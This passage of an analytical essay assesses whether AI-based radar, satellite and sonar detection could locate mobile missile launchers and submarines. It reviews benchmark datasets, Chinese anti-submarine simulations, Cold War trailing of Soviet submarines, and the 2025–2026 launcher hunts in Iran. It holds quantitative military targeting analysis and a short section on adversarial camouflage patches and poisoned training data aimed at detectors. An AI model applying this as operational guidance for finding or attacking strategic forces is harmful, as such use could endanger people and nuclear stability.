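A second image can help by filtering out random mistakes. If all the detector's mistakes were random, requiring it to report the same vehicle twice would leave 98 launchers and one false report. But many mistakes are not random, since a tanker lorry that looks like a launcher at noon will probably look like one at two o'clock. If half of the 1,000 false reports came from such lookalikes, about 500 would remain.

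### Vehicles in radar images

The standard test for recognising vehicles in radar images dates from the 1990s. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and the Air Force collected radar images of parked military vehicles and released many of them as the MSTAR dataset. Its usual version has images of ten vehicle types at a resolution of 0.3 metres. They include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer, but no ballistic missile launchers. Researchers normally train a network on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal, and test it on images taken at 15 degrees.

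Chen, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, reached 99.13% accuracy on this test, or about 21 mistakes in 2,425 images. In a harder test with four vehicle types and a radar looking down at 30 degrees, accuracy was 96.12%, so the error rate more than quadrupled.

These scores are partly an artefact of how the Air Force collected the images. Each type of vehicle stood on similar ground in the training and test images, so a network could learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li et al., 2023) measured how much each part of an image contributed to the answer and found that networks did rely on the background. That background would no longer help identify a launcher that had driven from a field to a car park.

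MSTAR also tests a different skill from the one an attacker needs. Every image contains one of ten types of vehicle, and the network only has to identify which, whereas an attacker's network would have to reject a million lorries. The test set is too small to show whether a detector's false-positive rate is low enough for that. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in 2,425 images, this would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.12%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 images without a false alarm.

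Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, released a successor to MSTAR with about ten times as many images. It contains more than 190,000 radar images of 40 vehicle types in varied scenes, and they used it to compare 15 recognition methods in seven kinds of test. The varied scenes make it harder for a network to succeed by memorising the background, although nobody was trying to hide the vehicles.

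### A search of south-eastern China

Marcum, Davis, Scott and colleagues at the University of Missouri came closer to a real search in *Rapid Broad Area Search and Detection of Chinese Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). They looked for air-defence sites in about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China, with fewer than 100 Chinese examples to train and test their networks. The best network averaged 98.2% accuracy on small image tiles.

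The researchers then ran the program on about 19.6 million image tiles, and it flagged about 9,300. A second program grouped neighbouring flagged tiles into a ranked list of about 2,100 possible sites. Four people with no experience analysing imagery reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes, about 81 times faster than an unaided search of the same area. Their score on a measure combining recall and precision was about 90%, nearly the same as for the unaided search.

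The network narrowed the analysts' search to about 0.15% of the land, and the analysts then removed most of its false reports. This works well for air-defence sites, which have a distinctive layout and stay where they are. At the same pace, one analyst would need about 22 minutes to check the 1,100 reports in the launcher example, and in that time a launcher could drive nearly 15 kilometres. Twenty analysts could finish in about a minute, but they would still have to decide whether vehicles that look like launchers really are.

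### Models pre-trained on satellite images

Developers now often use transfer learning, in which they take a network already trained on a large number of unlabelled images and adapt it to a new task. In one common method, the training program hides parts of each image and the network learns to fill them in. This teaches it what roads, roofs and vehicles usually look like, so developers need far fewer labelled examples for the final task.

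*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo, Seitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained on 493 million satellite images at a resolution of 0.6 metres, at which an 18-metre launcher is 30 pixels long. Some other models are useless for finding launchers, however much data they have learned from, because their images are too coarse. NASA and IBM's Prithvi-EO-2.0 uses images with a resolution of 30 metres, so the same launcher would be smaller than one pixel.

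Researchers have less radar data to train on. Li, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SARATR-X*, pre-trained a radar model on about 180,000 images of targets, roughly one for every 2,700 images in Meta's satellite collection. The shortage matters because an attacker needs radar most at night and under cloud. Governments with their own radar satellites presumably have many more images than the public.

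### The dispute over scarce training images

Much of the argument about AI and mobile launchers concerns whether a country could collect enough pictures of these launchers. Loss and Johnson (2019) argued in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* that it could not, and that better algorithms would not make up for the shortage. Loss worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Johnson was a computer scientist who had also worked there.

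Loss and Johnson began with class imbalance. Photographs of launchers are rare compared with photographs of ordinary lorries, so a network can improve its accuracy by hardly ever reporting a launcher. Developers could add synthetic images, such as distorted copies of real launcher photographs, but Loss and Johnson warned that the network would then start to report lorries that resemble the synthetic launchers.

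The first half of this argument now looks weak. Developers can penalise missed launchers more heavily than false reports during training, or show the network images of launchers more often. The Missouri group needed fewer than 100 Chinese examples to build a useful search tool, and pre-trained models have since made small sets of labelled images more useful.

In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks entirely on simulated radar images of vehicles, and the networks identified more than 95% of real images correctly. But this was another test of telling known vehicle types apart, and the simulations came from detailed computer models of those vehicles. An attacker might have to build such a model of a Chinese launcher from parade photographs. The experiment also didn't test how the networks would perform among a million lorries, where Loss and Johnson expected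 the false reports.

They also argued that greater image detail would require exponentially more memory and time, and compared the problem to finding the shortest route between many cities. The comparison is poor because a detector does not have to consider every combination of vehicles. It examines each piece of an image in turn, so searching twice the area takes about twice the work. Meta's training run on hundreds of millions of detailed satellite images also casts doubt on their claim.

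Two of their objections are much stronger. One is that the attacker wants to know a vehicle's function, but an image shows only its shape. If a defender builds a launcher that looks like an ordinary lorry, more photographs of ordinary launchers won't help identify it. The other is that an attacker cannot test the system on its real task, a nuclear first strike, before relying on it.

This second objection makes the shortage of images more serious for testing than for training. A detector needs 99.9% recall to find all 100 launchers nine times in ten. To show with 95% confidence that it has this recall, its developers would need about 3,000 independent images of real launchers, and it would have to recognise every one. A perfect score on 100 images would show only that recall was above 97%. Synthetic images can't replace real ones in this test, because it has to show that the detector works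 on real images. Repeated photographs of the same few launchers in the same garrison would not be independent tests.

Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that spies, aircraft and satellites could narrow the search before the AI ran, and that analysts could check its reports or send a drone to look again. The same sources would supply training data. Kallenborn cited reports of unidentified drones over the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which could have collected images of missile submarines and recorded when they left. That information would help an attacker decide where to begin a search, but it would do little for a sonar classifier, which needs recordings of the submarine under water.

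Kallenborn also thought that Loss and Johnson had set the standard too high, because an attacker can wait for a moment when it happens to have good tracks on every launcher instead of tracking them all constantly. Even an imperfect system would make such moments more frequent. This is a fair point, because concealment can fail for many launchers at once, and clear weather or a careless exercise could expose them together. But the attacker would have to recognise the moment, which brings back the problem of testing, because a detector's output does not show whether it has missed any launchers.

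The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Kallenborn accepted that AI was unlikely to endanger nuclear forces from day to day, and Loss and Johnson accepted that a government might order a strike with an imperfect system if it trusted its missile defences too much.

### Altered images and poisoned data

Both articles predicted that defenders would attack the software itself. A defender could change a launcher's appearance, or "poison" the training data by slipping in falsely labeled images. Kallenborn suggested doing the same to sonar classifiers with devices that imitate submarines.

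Adhikari, den Hollander, Tolios and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, tested a related trick by placing coloured patterns, designed to confuse a detector, on large military equipment in aerial images. A pattern covering only a small part of an object could stop the detector from finding the whole object. This would be harder for a defender facing an unknown military detector, since designing a good pattern is much easier with a copy of the software or something similar. A bright pattern on a launcher's roof might also attract a human analyst. Still, covering part of a vehicle costs very little, and the attacker might not discover that it worked until after the strike.

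### Recognising ships by their sound

Sonar classifiers often turn a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much sound there is at each frequency over time. Engines and pumps show up as steady lines, and propellers add a rhythm. A neural network can learn to recognise these patterns much as it would learn shapes in a photograph.

Navies do not publish recordings of modern missile submarines, so most open research uses surface ships. *ShipsEar* (Santos-Domínguez et al., 2016) released 90 recordings from the Spanish coast, covering 11 types of vessel. The paper's basic classifier sorted them into four vessel groups and one background-noise group with 75.4% accuracy. *DeepShip* (Irfan et al., 2021) released about 47 hours of recordings of 265 cargo ships, tankers, tugs and passenger ships. The paper's network sorted them into those four classes with 77.53% accuracy. Later networks have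 scored above 90% on both datasets.

Researchers usually cut the recordings into short clips, and the number of clips overstates how much independent data there is. Three-second clips would turn DeepShip into about 56,000 examples, but they would come from only 265 ships. If clips of one ship end up in both the training and test sets, the network can score well because it has fitted the sound of that ship, or even of the weather that day. A fair test uses only ships that were left out of training. Holding back a fifth of the ships would leave 53 for testing, and a score of 90% would then have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

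New submarines make the problem of unseen vessels worse. *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), by Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes changes to China's attack submarines. The Type 093B probably has an airbag mounting for its machinery, which would weaken the steady tones of the earlier Type 093A. The next class, the Type 095, is expected to use electric drive and do without reduction gears, another source of noise. A classifier trained on recordings of the older boats would rely on tones that the newer ones make faintly or not at all.

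The sound also changes in new waters, because the sea weakens some frequencies more than others and adds echoes. One remedy is to retrain the software on the spot. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin and the US Navy demonstrated a sonar system at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific, that operators can retrain rapidly. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, describes the same trial. Retraining could adapt the system to local noise and shipping within one deployment, but teaching it to recognize a submarine that nobody has recorded is a harder problem.

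Then there is the strength of the signal. Even a perfect detector misses more targets as the signal fades, and signal-detection theory gives the best it can do. Take a signal whose exact form is known, in steady random noise, and set the false-positive rate at 0.1%. The recall is then:

recall = Φ(*d* − 3.09)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the bell curve), and *d* measures how far the signal stands out from the noise. A recall of 99% requires a *d* of about 5.4. Each 6-decibel loss of signal halves *d*.

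| Loss of signal strength | Best possible recall |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 3 decibels | 77% |
| 6 decibels | 35% |
| 10 decibels | 8% |
| 15 decibels | 2% |

American submarines in the 2010s were an estimated 15 decibels quieter than Russian ones, so an ideal detector that caught nearly all of the Russian signals at a given distance would catch about one in 50 of the American ones. A real classifier does worse because the exact signal is unknown and the noise keeps changing. Better training can bring it closer to the ideal detector's performance, and a longer recording can raise that limit until conditions in the sea prevent further gains.

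Ships are a poor stand-in for submarines in these experiments. Large merchant ships commonly radiate more than 170 decibels, at least a million times the sound power of a Russian submarine radiating 110. Their propellers turn near the surface and form noisy bubbles, which a slow submarine at depth avoids. Tests on ship datasets therefore show that a neural network can sort loud sounds into broad classes, but not that it can find a quiet submarine among those ships.

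### Telling submarines from decoys

According to The Star's *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI* (2025), a team from the Chinese navy's armament department and the China State Shipbuilding Corporation used military data in a study that aimed to help high-speed torpedoes distinguish submarines from decoys. These torpedoes travel inside a bubble of vapour, and its noise masks much of the sonar echo.

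The team had few real examples of decoys, so it simulated some using recordings from a navy torpedo range. It then trained two networks against each other, one that produced artificial decoy signals and one that tried to detect flaws in them. This produced a large collection of artificial decoys for training a third network, the classifier. The classifier was right 92.2% of the time on average when tested on data from classified torpedo ranges. Its accuracy against the most sophisticated decoys rose from 61.3% to just over 80%.

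That is good evidence that synthetic data can ease a data shortage, but many errors remain. If four such decoys surround one submarine and the classifier is right about each of the five objects 80% of the time, it will accept an average of 0.8 submarines and 0.8 decoys, so half of the targets it accepts will be false. At 61.3% accuracy, nearly three-quarters would be false. The improvement is large for a navy that can fire several torpedoes, but the remaining errors are far too many for a disarming strike on a whole submarine force. Such a strike would also require finding the submarines first, whereas the torpedo starts close to one that someone has already found.

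### The 5% submarine

In August 2025 the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control* published a study by Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. It became known abroad through Stephen Chen's *South China Morning Post* article *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*. The study describes a system that combines data from buoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors, radar, and temperature and salinity measurements. The system builds a continuously updated picture of the water and selects where to search next.

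heise's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* reports that in computer simulations, the system located and tracked the submarine in about 95% of cases, even though the submarine could zigzag, stop moving or release decoys. An AI assistant also turned the data into short instructions for the crew. The developers hope to add drones, surface ships and underwater robots later.

DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the AI system located its target in about 95% of simulated cases. The widely quoted 5% is the remainder. Chen describes it as the share of submarines that would escape both detection and attack, while heise gives it as a submarine's chance of survival once the AI has located it. DW's narrower reading is the safest, because a navy that has located a submarine must still hit it. Neither DW nor heise gives the area searched, the number of sensors or the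 rate of false alarms, so the 95% is hard to compare with any other result.

*Knowledge-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Game* (Zeng, Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such details matter. This related study, by researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the same helicopter institute and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, simulated two aerial drones and a helicopter hunting one underwater drone in an area of 100 by 50 kilometres. The aerial drones carried cameras and magnetic detectors, and the helicopter dropped sonar buoys. The underwater drone tried to turn away when it detected a pursuer.

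The software learned by reinforcement learning, trying many actions and receiving points for good results, such as finding the target or searching new water. After 2,000 practice runs on a desktop computer, it found the target 93% of the time, in an average of eight minutes. A search with fixed rules succeeded 52% of the time and took 13 minutes.

Eight minutes is a very short time to search 5,000 square kilometres. Suppose each of the two aerial drones flies at 200 kilometres an hour and detects the target within 1.5 kilometres on either side. Together they would sweep 160 square kilometres in eight minutes. By the random-search formula, they would have about a 3% chance of finding a target that could be anywhere in the area. For a 93% chance, the area would have to be only about 60 square kilometres.

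The starting conditions probably explain this. Zeng and colleagues gave the searchers a probability map centred on the target's starting position, as if intelligence had just reported it. The simulated sensors may also have had a longer range than real magnetic detectors. Learning clearly improved the search, since the fixed-rule searchers had the same map and did much worse. But the 93% applies to the last stage of a hunt, after someone has found the target's approximate location.

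Starting with such information is normal in research on hunting submarines from the air. Liu and Nian (2025), in *On Influencing Factors of Anti-submarine Effectiveness of Sonar Buoys*, published in the same journal as Meng's study, also begin with prior information and use it to model where the submarine may be. Results from other simulations vary enormously:

| Simulated search | Searchers | Detection success |
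|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Buoys, underwater sensors and radar, linked together | about 95% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Two aerial drones and a helicopter | 93% |
| *On-call antisubmarine path planning for AUVs* | Three underwater drones | 92.67% |
| Same | Two underwater drones | 80.93% |
| *Probabilistic perception-based TS-DQN decision-making for autonomous USV submarine search* | One uncrewed surface vessel | 38.85% |

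The underwater drones were called to search for a submarine, and their planners predicted where it might have gone by simulating many possible routes. Adding a third drone raised their success rate by more than ten percentage points, while the improved algorithm raised it by seven points with two drones and less than one with three. For the lone surface vessel, the new algorithm did about 18 times better than the next best but still missed the submarine in most runs. The set-ups differ too much for the table to rank the algorithms, but it suggests that the reported percentages depend as much on the number of searchers and what they know at the start as on the AI.

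Critics of the Meng study concentrated on the sensors. RUSI points out that the simulation relied on several linked layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably on data about the target's sound. The sensors would have to be in the water already, so the method is better suited to seas that the Chinese navy controls and narrow passages that submarines must use. Black and Kaushal think the study supports the idea of a layered defence but does not show that China has one. They add that nothing in the reports shows that China has built and tested sensors, processing stations and underwater communications to the standard the simulation requires.

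They still take the threat seriously in those waters. A dense network, together with China's quiet diesel-electric submarines, could endanger American attack submarines near Taiwan. American missile submarines are in much less danger because they can stay out of the area.

Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could improve submarine hunting by sorting data from many sensors, but that the underwater environment made this difficult. He called a fully networked system an interesting goal that seemed optimistic for now. DW also suggested that publicity for the study might be psychological warfare. A year later, Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) judged that physics still kept the seas "far from transparent".

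The claim about Meng's system that needs the most caution is that it resists decoys. The simulated submarine could use only the decoys and manoeuvres that the researchers had programmed. When the torpedo team tested its classifier on data from real ranges, the best decoys still fooled it nearly one time in five.

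## The record of real hunts and deployed surveillance systems

Unlike simulations and test datasets, real hunts involve crews whose lives depend on hiding and commanders who must act on doubtful reports. The most successful hunts took place at sea during the Cold War, and the largest recent ones were the American and Israeli campaigns against Iran's missile launchers in 2025 and 2026.

### Following Soviet missile submarines

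In the 1960s, Soviet submarines had to cross much of the Atlantic to threaten the United States because their missiles had short ranges. Most came from bases in the north-west of the Soviet Union and passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with a network of seabed hydrophones called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), which used a layer of the deep ocean that traps sound. Sound travels most slowly in this layer because the water is already cold but the pressure is not yet high enough to speed the sound up again. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) reports that SOSUS could detect submarines hundreds of miles away.

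SOSUS gave only a rough position, which the navy passed to patrol aircraft or a quiet attack submarine. The attack submarine then followed the Soviet boat, in some cases for its entire patrol. If the submarine lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the Soviet boat again and direct the submarine back to it. American submarines trailed Soviet ones so often, and so closely, that they collided with them at least three times in 1970 alone.

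The Soviet Union answered with the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home, so the submarines no longer had to pass the gap. They patrolled in bastions too shallow for the deep sound layer, where other Soviet forces defended them. The US Navy responded with ships that towed long, sensitive sonar arrays, with hydrophones that it could lay quickly near a bastion, and with attack submarines that picked up Deltas as they left port. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk and learned the timing and tactics of patrols from them. Intelligence centres combined these sources into a daily report on where each Soviet submarine was.

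Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and had an attack submarine trailing those at sea. He felt "very comfortable" that the navy could seriously damage the Soviet missile submarine force at short notice. Civilian experts had thought this far-fetched. The physicist Richard Garwin called it inconceivable that a navy could covertly trail a whole fleet for long.

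Long and Green conclude that scholars have seriously underrated the hunters. Their evidence is strong for the 1960s and early 1970s, when the trails and collisions happened. It is thinner for the bastion years, relying on officers' recollections and on signs that Moscow, which had spies inside the US Navy, took the threat seriously. Nobody tested whether the navy could have sunk every boat at once. Many officers claimed it could target a substantial portion of the force, but Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

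Secrecy also distorts the record and can make tracking look either harder or easier than it was. Outsiders who doubted the navy in the 1980s did not know what its sensors could do, and outsiders today may be making the same mistake. But officers who remember successful trails have less reason to describe the submarines that got away.

### How much of that advantage is left

The noise of Soviet submarines helped the Americans most. Under the simple spreading rule used earlier, a sonar that detects a modern 110-decibel Russian submarine at 10 kilometres would detect a 150-decibel Soviet one at 1,000 kilometres. Losses in real seawater would shorten the second range, but the large difference helps explain how the Americans could once monitor much of an ocean with a few seabed arrays. They have lost most of that advantage against today's Russian submarines.

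More of it remains against China. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes China's Type 094 missile submarines as two orders of magnitude noisier than their American and Russian counterparts, which would be 20 decibels. The open estimates given earlier put the gap with Russian boats at no more than 10 decibels. *Exposed Undersea* (Martinson 2025) examines what Chinese officers write about American surveillance. They consider it extremely likely that the United States detects their submarines leaving port, and fairly likely that it could intercept them in nearby seas. Officers who want money for new submarines have a motive to stress the weakness of the old ones, but *Undersea sensors* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, also credits the American network with detecting many, if not most, enemy submarines across much of the world's oceans.

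China may escape some of this, as the Soviet Union did. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, written for a US congressional commission, cites a Pentagon map on which China's newest submarine missile, with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, can reach most of the continental United States from suitable patrol areas. A submarine in those areas would not have to pass the American sensors farther out. Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, also expects China's next missile submarine, the Type 096, to be about as quiet as an improved Russian Akula-class boat. It would be China's first truly survivable missile submarine, and the Pentagon expects it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

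The sensor network is also vulnerable to attack. Army Recognition's *China’s Strategy to Undermine the US Undersea Surveillance Network* reports that Chinese experts think they could paralyse the whole system by disabling enough of its sensors. During the Cold War, the United States trailed submarines in peacetime, when nobody was attacking the hydrophones. An attack submarine already trailing its target could keep following it after SOSUS-type arrays were lost, but if it lost contact, it would have less help finding the target again.

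### Soviet launchers and Iraqi Scuds

The United States also tried to track Soviet missiles on land. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its road-mobile SS-25, a presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack "relocatable targets". According to a declassified National Security Agency history quoted by Long and Green, the requirement was to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force. That was far short of disarming the Soviet Union. Destroying 75% of Russia's present 198 mobile intercontinental launchers would leave about 50.

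Intercepting radio transmissions was the main way to find mobile launchers. A launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle and at least one guard vehicle, and their crews may radio one another as well as headquarters. Satellites that receive the same transmission from different directions can locate its source, though only to within an area several kilometres wide. Reading the messages could be more useful. Analysts need years of observation to learn which forest clearing each site number refers to, but once they know, a single message from a crew reporting its arrival at a numbered site gives the launcher's position.

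How well this worked is still secret, and censors removed two pages on it from the NSA history. Long and Green cite a Russian officer who, relying on Western press reports, wrote that intercepted signals had revealed the locations of rail-mobile SS-24 missiles. That suggests some detections but does not show that anyone tracked the missiles continuously. The Reagan administration also funded a stealthy drone to watch launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready and the government cancelled it. Even with good locations, the air force would have needed time to retarget its missiles. A 1988 analysis found that new procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would cover about 8 kilometres in that time.

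The 1991 Gulf War was the first well-documented combat test of hunting mobile missiles. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers without one confirmed kill, according to the analyst James Acton, whom Long and Green quote. In the thesis *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, US Air Force major Stanley (2006) calls the hunt "haphazard and unsuccessful".

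Long and Green think people draw the wrong lesson from the Gulf War Scud hunt. Before the war, the coalition had not studied the Scud force or identified its launch sites and hiding places. Iraqi crews took orders by landline and courier, which left little to intercept. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide. American pilots took few risks because the Scuds carried conventional warheads. The pilots were also dropping conventional bombs, which need a much more exact target location than nuclear weapons do.

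The point about preparation is convincing, since an attacker would study a nuclear force for years. The point about radio is less convincing, because a nuclear state could avoid radio, as the Iraqis did. Long and Green reply that couriers and landlines would slow retaliation and tie launchers to places where they could receive orders. Those are real drawbacks, but a government might accept them if it believed that radio would give its launchers away. Nuclear weapons can destroy a launcher whose location is known only roughly, but this quickly uses up warheads, as the earlier calculations showed.

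Long and Green also list tools that the United States has acquired since 1991, including the RQ-170 stealth drone, ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks, trackers that agents can hide on vehicles, and a system first used in Iraq that combines intercepts from ground, air and space to locate a telephone in real time. Long and Green published before Israel and the United States used drones, satellites and spies against several hundred launchers in Iran.

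### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 after years of preparation, which CSIS says included smuggling strike drones into the country. Israel already knew roughly where to look for Iran's missiles. The defence publisher Janes describes Iranian missile bases as tunnels and bunkers, mostly in mountain valleys. Many of the missiles could fly only 1,200 to 1,400 kilometres, so the most important bases were those in the west, within reach of Tel Aviv.

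Much of what followed depended on control of the air. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, explains that Iran could not protect its launchers as they came out of the tunnels. Israeli aircraft hit both the launchers and the tunnel entrances, trapping the missiles still inside.

The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) reports that satellites took over 12,000 images covering tens of millions of square kilometres, and that drones carried out more than 500 strikes and interdictions. If the images covered 30 million square kilometres, that would be about 18 times the area of Iran, or enough to image the whole country one and a half times a day during the 12-day war. Operators would have looked much more often at the missile bases and less often elsewhere. Satellites could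 not have followed launchers across open country at that rate, so aircraft and drones that could wait over a known valley must have done much of the tracking.

Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles, and later waves contained only tens. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran's missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage*, which summarises an article by Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda, gives a higher figure, about half of an estimated 400 launchers. Iran still fired roughly 500 missiles at Israel during the war. By Israel's count, only 31 struck populated areas.

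### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *Epic Fury*, American forces concentrated on missiles and air defences in the south while Israeli forces covered the north. The Times of Israel's *IDF* (2026) reports that the Israeli military claimed air superiority over parts of the country within 24 hours. This time Iran had dispersed launchers and hidden them in barns, in thickets and under bridges, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026). Other launchers stayed in the tunnels, and Israel Hayom's *Iran's missile cities turn into death traps as US, Israel hunt launchers* (2026) describes satellite images of launchers burning near tunnel entrances.

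JNS's *Israeli Air Force demolished 300 Iranian missile launchers* (2026) reported that by 3 March Israel was already claiming to have destroyed 300 launchers after more than 1,600 sorties. That is roughly one launcher for every five sorties, although some of the sorties targeted missile stores. In 1991, a similar number of sorties produced no confirmed kills.

Progress then stalled. Around 8 March, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported an Israeli claim that 75% of launchers had been destroyed, up from 65% two days earlier. By 12 March the Israeli figure was back to about two-thirds, and The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) described it as largely unchanged after a week of intensive strikes. The Times of Israel later reported a claim that about 70% of some 500 launchers had been destroyed or disabled. The strikes had probably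 hit the easy targets in the first few days, leaving launchers that were better hidden or deeper underground.

### Destroyed, trapped or merely silent

In early April, after five weeks of bombing, American intelligence thought that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israeli officials thought that only 20 to 25% could still operate. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability*, attribute the gap partly to definitions. The American figure may include launchers that bombs had buried without destroying, which the Israeli figure leaves out.

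If both counts were right, Israel and the United States had destroyed about half the launchers and trapped a quarter or slightly more, leaving the rest usable. *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*, a news report from the same week, gives Israel's estimate of the original force as 470, which would mean about 235 launchers destroyed, 120 to 140 trapped, and 95 to 120 still usable.

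A month later, Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reported American assessments that Iran still fielded about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile facilities. If half the launcher force had really been destroyed in April, digging out trapped launchers could account for no more than 50%. The other 20%, or about 94 launchers, must reflect repairs, new construction or an overcount of the original kills, all of which are plausible. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* reported in April that Iran could repair many of its launchers, and The Times of Israel described new ones as fairly simple to build.

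The tunnels survived partly because the Pentagon had few weapons that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. Planners mostly aimed at the entrances instead. Iran reopened the entrances with heavy equipment, and the attackers then started bombing the bulldozers.

Iran's rate of fire fell much further than its number of launchers. By 19 March the Pentagon was reporting a 90% drop in missile attacks on American forces. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that launches at Israel fell from 100 on the first day to fewer than 15 a day after a week. A launcher that stops firing may be wrecked or buried, but its crew may also be hiding, or its commanders may be saving missiles. Israeli intelligence also saw growing signs of crews refusing to launch (Jerusalem Post, 2026). But sources told Britzky and colleagues that Iran had managed to fire its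 launchers and then move them before anyone could track them.

In a conventional war, preventing a launcher from firing is almost as good as destroying it, but for a disarming strike, the number of missiles fired on the first day matters more than the later decline in launches. Israel Hayom reports that Iran fired more than 500 missiles in the first days of the war, before the suppression of its launchers had taken full effect. In 2025, about 6% of Iran's missiles struck populated areas. At that rate, six of the 100 missiles fired at Israel on the first day would have done so, and if Iran had been a nuclear power, each could have destroyed much of a city.

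| | Iraq, 1991 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, February–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding launchers | Air patrols, little to intercept | Satellites, drones and spies, after years of study | Satellites and drones, with software to combine reports |
| Hiding places | Sites the coalition had not identified | Tunnel bases in mountain valleys | Tunnels, barns, thickets and bridges |
| Control of the air | Coalition | Israel | United States and Israel |
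| Launchers destroyed | None confirmed in about 1,500 sorties | 120 to about 200 claimed | 300 claimed in four days, later 65–75% destroyed or disabled |
| Later evidence | No correction to the zero | Iran rebuilt its force within months | US intelligence: half intact in April, 70% fielded in May |

Even after two wars, with aircraft overhead for weeks, the attackers had only a rough count of Iran's missiles. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) gives pre-war estimates ranging from 2,500 to 6,000. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported that American officials put the remaining stock at 1,500 to 2,500. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

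### What AI did in the Iranian campaigns

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the best-documented system, the American Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. In that war, it combined large volumes of radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how to carry out the attack. The description covers targets of every kind and includes no figures for how many launchers the system found or missed. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for errors that killed civilians.

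Israeli sources are vaguer. Calcalist's *From drones to warnings* reports that a senior officer listed mission planning, drone detection and more accurate civilian alerts as uses of AI in the 2026 war, but not finding launchers. All Israel News mentions AI-driven data processing in support of missions against Iranian missiles but gives no details.

A system called Tashan is more relevant to finding launchers. According to Ynet, the Israeli Air Force uses it to locate launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire, though Ynet's description does not mention AI. Like the radar satellites meant to find North Korean launchers after they fired, it cannot prevent the first shot.

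AI may have contributed much more than any of these accounts reveal. The public evidence shows that both militaries used AI to handle data and plan strikes faster. But the evidence does not separate AI's effect from the effects of air superiority, spies and years of mapping, any of which could explain the early successes without AI.

### China's undersea network

China is working on a network of the kind that once served the US Navy, with more types of sensor. Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, testimony by a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the five layers of its Transparent Ocean programme:

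- seabed observatories and listening arrays, connected by cable
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- ocean-watching satellites
- an AI system for fusing the data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain"

Horowitz judges that the whole network, from the sensors to the algorithms, is still in research and prototyping. Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is difficult, although the favourable geography near China's coast makes the network a growing threat to American submarines there.

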